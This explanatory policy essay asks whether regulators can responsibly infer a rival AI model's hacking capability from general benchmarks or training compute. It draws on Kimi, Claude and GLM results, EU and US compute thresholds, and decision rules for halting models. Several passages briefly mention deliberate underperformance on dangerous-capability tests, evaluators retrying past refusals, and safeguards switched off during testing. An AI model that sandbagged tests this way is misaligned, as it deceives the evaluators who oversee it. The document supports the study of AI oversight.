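In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided an unusually clean test of whether general scores predict dangerous capabilities. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws,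 and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

The uncut version gained 2.9 logits over K3, and the cuts removed 0.8 logits of that gain. A general index should respond very differently to the two changes.

A general index would have shown some of the rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro, but probably not enough. K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), has the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning, so a forecast from pretraining compute or loss would have stayed at 33%. With the slope of 3 from the earlier worked interval, three months of typical frontier progress raises an index-based forecast from 33% to 43%. Even a full year's progress in those three months would raise it only to 72%.

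The index would probably not have shown the cuts at all. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, so the two versions should have nearly the same ordinary test scores and forecast. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

A regulator who ignored the cuts would overestimate K3.1 Pro, which is an error on the safe side. But if most developers in the sample filter their training data and the rival doesn't, the forecast will be too low, which is more dangerous. Here the difference was only 9.5 points, but it came from one company's filter on one in-house test. The weights are also public, so outsiders could train the model on the missing material, and its score may soon rise above 81%.

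Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training. The model scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a hard software test, up from its predecessor's 53.4%, The Decoder reports. On CyberGym, a hacking test, it scored 73.1%, about the same as its predecessor's 73.8%. If the CyberGym score had risen by as many logits as the SWE-bench Pro score, it would have been about 82%.

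Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5, released in July, without targeted hacking practice. The model was still better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic attributes to general progress. This is good evidence that some dangerous skill comes with general ability whether or not a developer wants it. But the gain was uneven. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the model matched Claude Mythos 5 on many general evaluations. Quartz (2026) reports that it found software flaws almost as often (79.4% against 80%) but turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Both models come from Anthropic, so correcting for how its models usually differ from the index would not have predicted this gap.

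Kimi K3, the model before the cuts, also had a large gap between its general and cyber scores. It did very well for an open-weight model on general benchmarks, but scored 32% on ExploitBench in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 achieved the most severe outcome that the test measures on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about hacking if that model refused to help with it.

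K3 also completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack once in ten attempts. It would have met a trigger defined as any complete attack, but not one defined as the top level of ExploitBench. The regulator has to decide which trigger matters before choosing what to forecast.

### What a model scores and what it can do

So far the forecasts have been compared with measured scores, but these can be well below what a model could do with a better setup. The setup makes a large difference on long tasks. The Decoder reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex had a hacking time horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress.

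UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare results over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. It also finds that recent models benefit more from larger token budgets than older ones. A regulator who fits a curve to the capped scores will therefore underestimate the newest models most, and these are the most likely to be near a trigger.

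Scores vary when a test is repeated. CAISI's early July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, but its joint report with UK AISI later that month gives 24%. The model can also change. UK AISI received a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated network that no model had completed before.

Refusals lower scores in a different way. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the tasks on a dangerous-skill test but refuses 30% of all the tasks, regardless of difficulty. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score is 49%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Without those retries, they would have reported a lower score.

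Developers of closed models add further safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. CAISI switched these off when it tested the American models, to measure the most they could do, but left the models' trained refusals in place. The public uses versions with the safeguards on. An open-weight model has no such outer layer once someone runs it on their own machines, and users can often train away its refusals too.

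A model can have at least two valid scores on the same test, one for what the public can get it to do and one for what it can do with its safeguards off. If a trigger is meant to limit capability, the regulator needs the second score for every model used in the fit. Mixing the two would distort the estimated link between general and dangerous skills. For example, if A's score came from tests with the safeguards off and the other developers' scores came from the products they sell, the fitted curve would be too low, and so would the forecast for B.

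## Could a regulator responsibly act on an estimated score?

A regulator with a forecast for B could use it to decide which models to test first, to demand data, to presume that B has crossed the trigger unless its developer shows otherwise, or to halt B. A wrong forecast does little harm in the first case and a great deal in the last, so the later uses require more accurate forecasts.

To choose whom to test first, the regulator only needs to put the rivals in roughly the right order. Suppose two rivals have forecasts of 50% and 60% on the decisive test. With the errors from the worked interval in the section on unseen developers, and assuming those errors are independent, forecasts from ordinary scores would order the two correctly about 71% of the time, and forecasts from compute alone about 59% of the time. Both are better than chance, and a wrong order only delays a test. The regulator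 should still test some developers at random to catch rivals that the method badly underestimates. Random tests would also give researchers results from developers the method has never seen, which they now lack.

A weak forecast is enough to justify demanding data from B, since B would lose only some staff time and some secrecy. In the worked example, the interval was narrowest when a sibling of B's model had taken the decisive test and widest when only compute was known. The regulator should therefore ask first for B's smaller models to take the decisive test, then for ordinary scores measured under standard conditions, and last for the compute figure.

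A presumption shifts the burden of proof to B, and how accurate it has to be depends on how easily B can rebut it. If B can run the decisive test in a week with an independent observer present, a wrong presumption delays B by a week. If nobody has a usable test, or nobody would believe a low score because B could have made its model underperform on purpose, the presumption amounts to a halt.

### Laws that already infer capability from compute

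Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

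A developer that doesn't rebut the presumption has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but can keep selling it. The Commission has to use separate powers to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can also demand access to the model and test it. So the Act imposes duties based on an estimate from compute, and lets the Commission gather direct evidence when it wants to go further.

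California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither lets developers rebut the classification. SB 53 defines any general-purpose model above the threshold as a frontier model, counting compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The model's developer must file transparency and incident reports whatever its benchmark scores.

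A fixed compute threshold stops serving its purpose over time, and whether it becomes too lax or too strict depends on what that purpose was. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability reachable with a given amount of compute rises by about 0.30 units a year, while the frontier rises by 0.55. If the threshold is meant to catch models above an absolute level of danger, it becomes too lax. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP three years ago now takes about 5 × 10²². If it is meant to catch models that match the most advanced ones, as in the AI Act, it becomes too strict, because a model at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP falls another 0.25 units behind the frontier every year.

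The Commission can move its threshold in either direction. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced in July, also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ but would let the regulator only raise it. The regulator would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are a reason to lower the threshold.

According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the July definitions, those models would not count as frontier models, so the bill's emergency orders could not apply to them, however well they did on a dangerous-skill test. The rival most likely to fall outside these orders is one that reaches A's capability with a fraction of A's compute.

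### When one model's results can stand in for another's

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to what a regulator would want to do with B. It lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. The comparison covers one risk at a time, and the conditions are strict:

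- The reference model has passed the Code's full risk assessment, or was on the market before the Code came out.
- The developer knows the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted when the developer built the reference model itself.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
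- The developer foresees no new way for the model to cause harm, and knows of no difference between the two models that would increase the risk.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for whatever it doesn't know about the reference model and for measurement error.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar industry practice, which it calls relative capability assessment. A developer might check, for example, whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe to release. The comparison works best for models well behind the frontier. The developer needs to give both models the same prompts, distinguish refusals from inability, and use benchmarks that track broad ability and that leading models haven't saturated. If the new model comes close to a threshold, the developer should run deeper tests. A developer can also argue that its model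 is about as capable as one that certain safeguards have made safe, but then it has to apply those safeguards too.

Developers use both versions of the stand-in to clear models, not to classify them as dangerous, and they can run the light benchmarks on the new model. A regulator who wanted to treat B's model as dangerous because A's is dangerous would have to make the opposite inference, usually with less information about both models.

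Even in the permitted direction, the stand-in depends on choosing the right benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 looked weaker than Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but easily beat it on PortBench.

### How likely does a crossing have to be?

Let p be the probability that B has crossed the trigger, H the cost of a needless halt and M the cost of missing a crossing. If the regulator halts B, the expected cost is (1 − p) × H. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Halting is the cheaper choice when

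p > H/(H + M).

If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as halting needlessly, a halt is justified when the probability of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Both worked cases are well above that, at 37% with compute alone and 22% with ordinary scores, even though the regulator's best guess in both is that B is below the trigger.

Nobody has measured the ratio, so nine is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Suppose a needless halt costs $1 billion and one missed crossing in ten leads to a disaster. If the disaster does $90 billion of damage, a missed crossing costs $9 billion on average and the threshold is 10%. If it does $1 billion of damage, a missed crossing costs $100 million on average and the threshold is 91%. The table gives the ratio at which each worked case would justify a halt. Its last column keeps the ratio at nine and gives the lowest forecast that would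 still lead to a halt, with the trigger at 60%.

| What the regulator knows about B | Chance that B reaches 60%, if the forecast is 50% | A halt pays if a missed crossing costs at least | Lowest forecast that leads to a halt, at a ratio of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 37% | 1.7 times a needless halt | 23% |
| Ordinary scores | 22% | 3.5 times | 43% |
| Ordinary scores and a sibling's result | 9% | 10 times | 50% |

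The last column is awkward because a rival with a forecast of 30% would face a halt if the regulator knew only its compute, but not if the rival had published its ordinary scores. When a forecast is below the trigger, knowing less widens the interval and puts more of it above the trigger, so the regulator would halt some developers mainly because it knew little about them.

Halting a model on the basis of an estimated score is defensible if disclosure is easy and the developer is responsible for the missing scores. A developer that knows its model is weak can then avoid a halt by disclosing its scores, and if such developers disclose, silence itself becomes suspicious. Hiding the scores doesn't help a developer with a strong model much, because the regulator would act anyway at a forecast of 30%. But a small company that has never run the standard benchmarks, or one whose models are too unusual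 for the method, would face a halt for reasons unrelated to danger.

The rule also leaves out the option of testing B. If the loss from a needless halt is set at 1, halting B at p = 37% has an expected loss of 0.63, because the halt is needless 63% of the time. A perfect test would avoid that loss, so it's worth running if the total loss from testing, including its price, is below 0.63. If B's model stays off during a two-week test and the alternative is a 90-day halt, the pause has an expected loss of about 0.10 (14/90 × 0.63), plus the price of the test.

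Direct tests also make mistakes. If a test misses one crossing in five because the model refused some tasks or ran out of tokens, the missed crossings add 0.37 × 0.2 × 9, or 0.67, and testing is worse than halting on the estimate. On these numbers, testing is better only if it misses fewer than about one crossing in six. A quick, shallow test that the developer runs itself may not be that accurate.

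How quickly outsiders can test a model depends on their access to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI had published results by early July. CAISI didn't need permission because the weights were public. An estimate is most useful for a closed model that its developer uses only internally. The regulator is likely to have no published scores for such a model, so it would have to base its estimate on compute, or on loss if the developer has disclosed it.

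### What the bills in Congress would allow

Three major bills to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in who would do the measuring:

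| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | compliance with federal safety standards, a blocked release, an emergency halt, limits on capability growth |
| MONITOR Act | independent verification organisations | no release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | independent verification organisations | a block on dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

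Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the regulator wouldn't need an estimated score for a model awaiting release, because an untested model stays off the market. The regulator might still want an estimate for a model the company is using internally.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", but these would be hard to enforce from outside. The error bars on Epoch AI's public index can span half a year of progress, so a regulator couldn't use the index to tell whether a company had stayed within a yearly limit.

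The question of whether to act on an estimated score is most pressing for emergency powers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, a 2026 statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Commerce Secretary would get this authority almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period the Secretary could halt B but might have no evaluators at B to test it, and would be tempted to rely on an estimate.

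Another House bill, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's effect on an untested rival model would depend on how the department judged that capability.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, explains that the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions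 for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

It isn't obvious whether a 37% chance would satisfy such a procedure. In formal hearings, US agencies usually have to show that their case is more likely true than not. If the question were whether B had crossed the trigger, the Secretary would lose at 37%. The decision rule gives the same 50% standard when the two mistakes are equally bad, but a regulator who thinks a missed crossing is nine times worse would want a lower one. If the question were whether B's model posed a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster, which is how the bill defines a catastrophic risk, 37% might be enough. The Secretary would still have to connect a benchmark score to a disaster, which under the bill means a single incident causing more than 50 deaths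 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The July version would also have given the government better evidence about some rivals than any estimate. Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to hire a verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. The organisation would have had 72 hours to report a model that it judged an imminent catastrophic risk. Smaller rivals would have had no such verifier, so the regulator would still have had to rely on estimates for them.

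### The case for acting on an estimate, and the case against

A regulator can estimate B's score quickly and without B's help. A developer can refuse access, delay it for months or dispute the testing conditions, but it can't stop anyone from fitting a regression. If A's model has crossed the trigger and the regulator leaves B alone until somebody tests B's model, the regulator is acting as if B's chance of having crossed were too low to justify intervening. An explicit forecast, with an interval that reflects its uncertainty, at least lets people argue with that judgement.

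The objection is that B would be halted because of somebody else's result, though B's own model did not change when A's crossed the trigger. The regulator does learn something from A's score, which proves that current methods can reach that level and helps to calibrate the decisive test at the top of its range. But a consistent regulator would already have a forecast for B, and would act whenever the probability that B's model had reached the trigger passed the threshold. If only A's crossing can set off a halt for B, then B's treatment depends on when somebody happened to test A.

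Developers also control most of the data. They publish scores today because high scores sell products. Once a high forecast could lead to a halt, they would have reasons to publish fewer scores, put little effort into the tests, and let their pretraining loss rise in the ways Kaplan described. An estimate that worked on the models of 2026 might fail within a year of becoming law, because developers' responses to the rule would have changed the data.

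There is also little evidence that these methods work on unseen developers, as the small tests by Smola and Amin showed. A regulator that halted a company based on such a method would have trouble saying how often the method had been wrong before.

These objections weigh much less against using estimates to request data or prioritize a model for testing than against using them to order a halt. A regulator could reasonably do the first two now. It could also reasonably presume that the threshold has been crossed if B has a fast and credible way to rebut the presumption. On present evidence, a halt based on an estimate alone is defensible only as a short pause while somebody tests the model, or when the developer refuses to allow testing.

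### What a defensible estimate would publish

Emergency powers need defined evidence to set them off, as Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 blog post, argues about the current proposals. When the evidence is an estimate, the regulator should publish:

- The data: every model and score in the fit, who ran each test, which tools and token limits they used, and whether the safeguards were on.
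- The method, in full. The regulator should fix it before calculating B's forecast, and ideally before A crosses the trigger, so that nobody can choose the method that gives the answer they want.
- A prediction interval for one new model from one new developer, and the probability of a crossing. The regulator should also state the cost ratio that makes that probability high enough to act on.
- The method's past accuracy, from leaving out one developer at a time. This should include every miss and its direction, since an average can hide the one developer the method badly underestimated.
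- A route of appeal, with a named tester, a deadline for the result, and an automatic end to the order if B's model scores below the trigger under agreed conditions.

Past accuracy is the hardest of these to provide, because there are so few developers. If the regulator checked its 90% intervals on ten developers, a method whose intervals contain the score only 70% of the time would still get at least nine right about 15% of the time. The regulator would need to keep publishing forecasts for every new release before anyone has tested it, then check them against the results, as Ruan and colleagues did with their formulas.

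Some of the data will be confidential, and the tasks in a dangerous-skill test can be hazardous to publish. The regulator could keep both from the public but still give them to B's lawyers and an independent statistician, because B can't challenge an estimate it can't reproduce.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The main alternative is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with standing access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted the idea. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company, not only the willing ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

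A developer's risk report can rely on evidence that no regression on public data could recover. METR, an outside reviewer, noted that the section on automated research in a February 2026 Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

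This kind of access would settle most cases in which a regulator might otherwise rely on an estimate. An evaluator inside B could run the decisive test on B's actual model, with the safeguards off and a large token budget, before B used the model internally. If every evaluator ran the same test in the same way, scores would also be comparable across developers, which they rarely are today.

Evaluators can come to depend on the company that hosts them, and a determined developer could show them a weaker version of the model. Companies outside the regulator's jurisdiction wouldn't have them at all. Many of the leading Chinese models have public weights, so outsiders can test them directly, but that doesn't help with closed foreign models.

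A forecast would still be useful as a check on the evaluators' results. Suppose B's ordinary scores predict 50% on the decisive test, with a typical error of 0.53 logits, and the evaluators measure 20%. The gap is 2.6 times the typical error, large enough to investigate. The model may have refused some of the tasks, the token limit may have been too tight, or B may have held the model back. The explanation may also be innocent, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had removed hacking material from its training. B could support such an explanation by showing the evaluators its training data.
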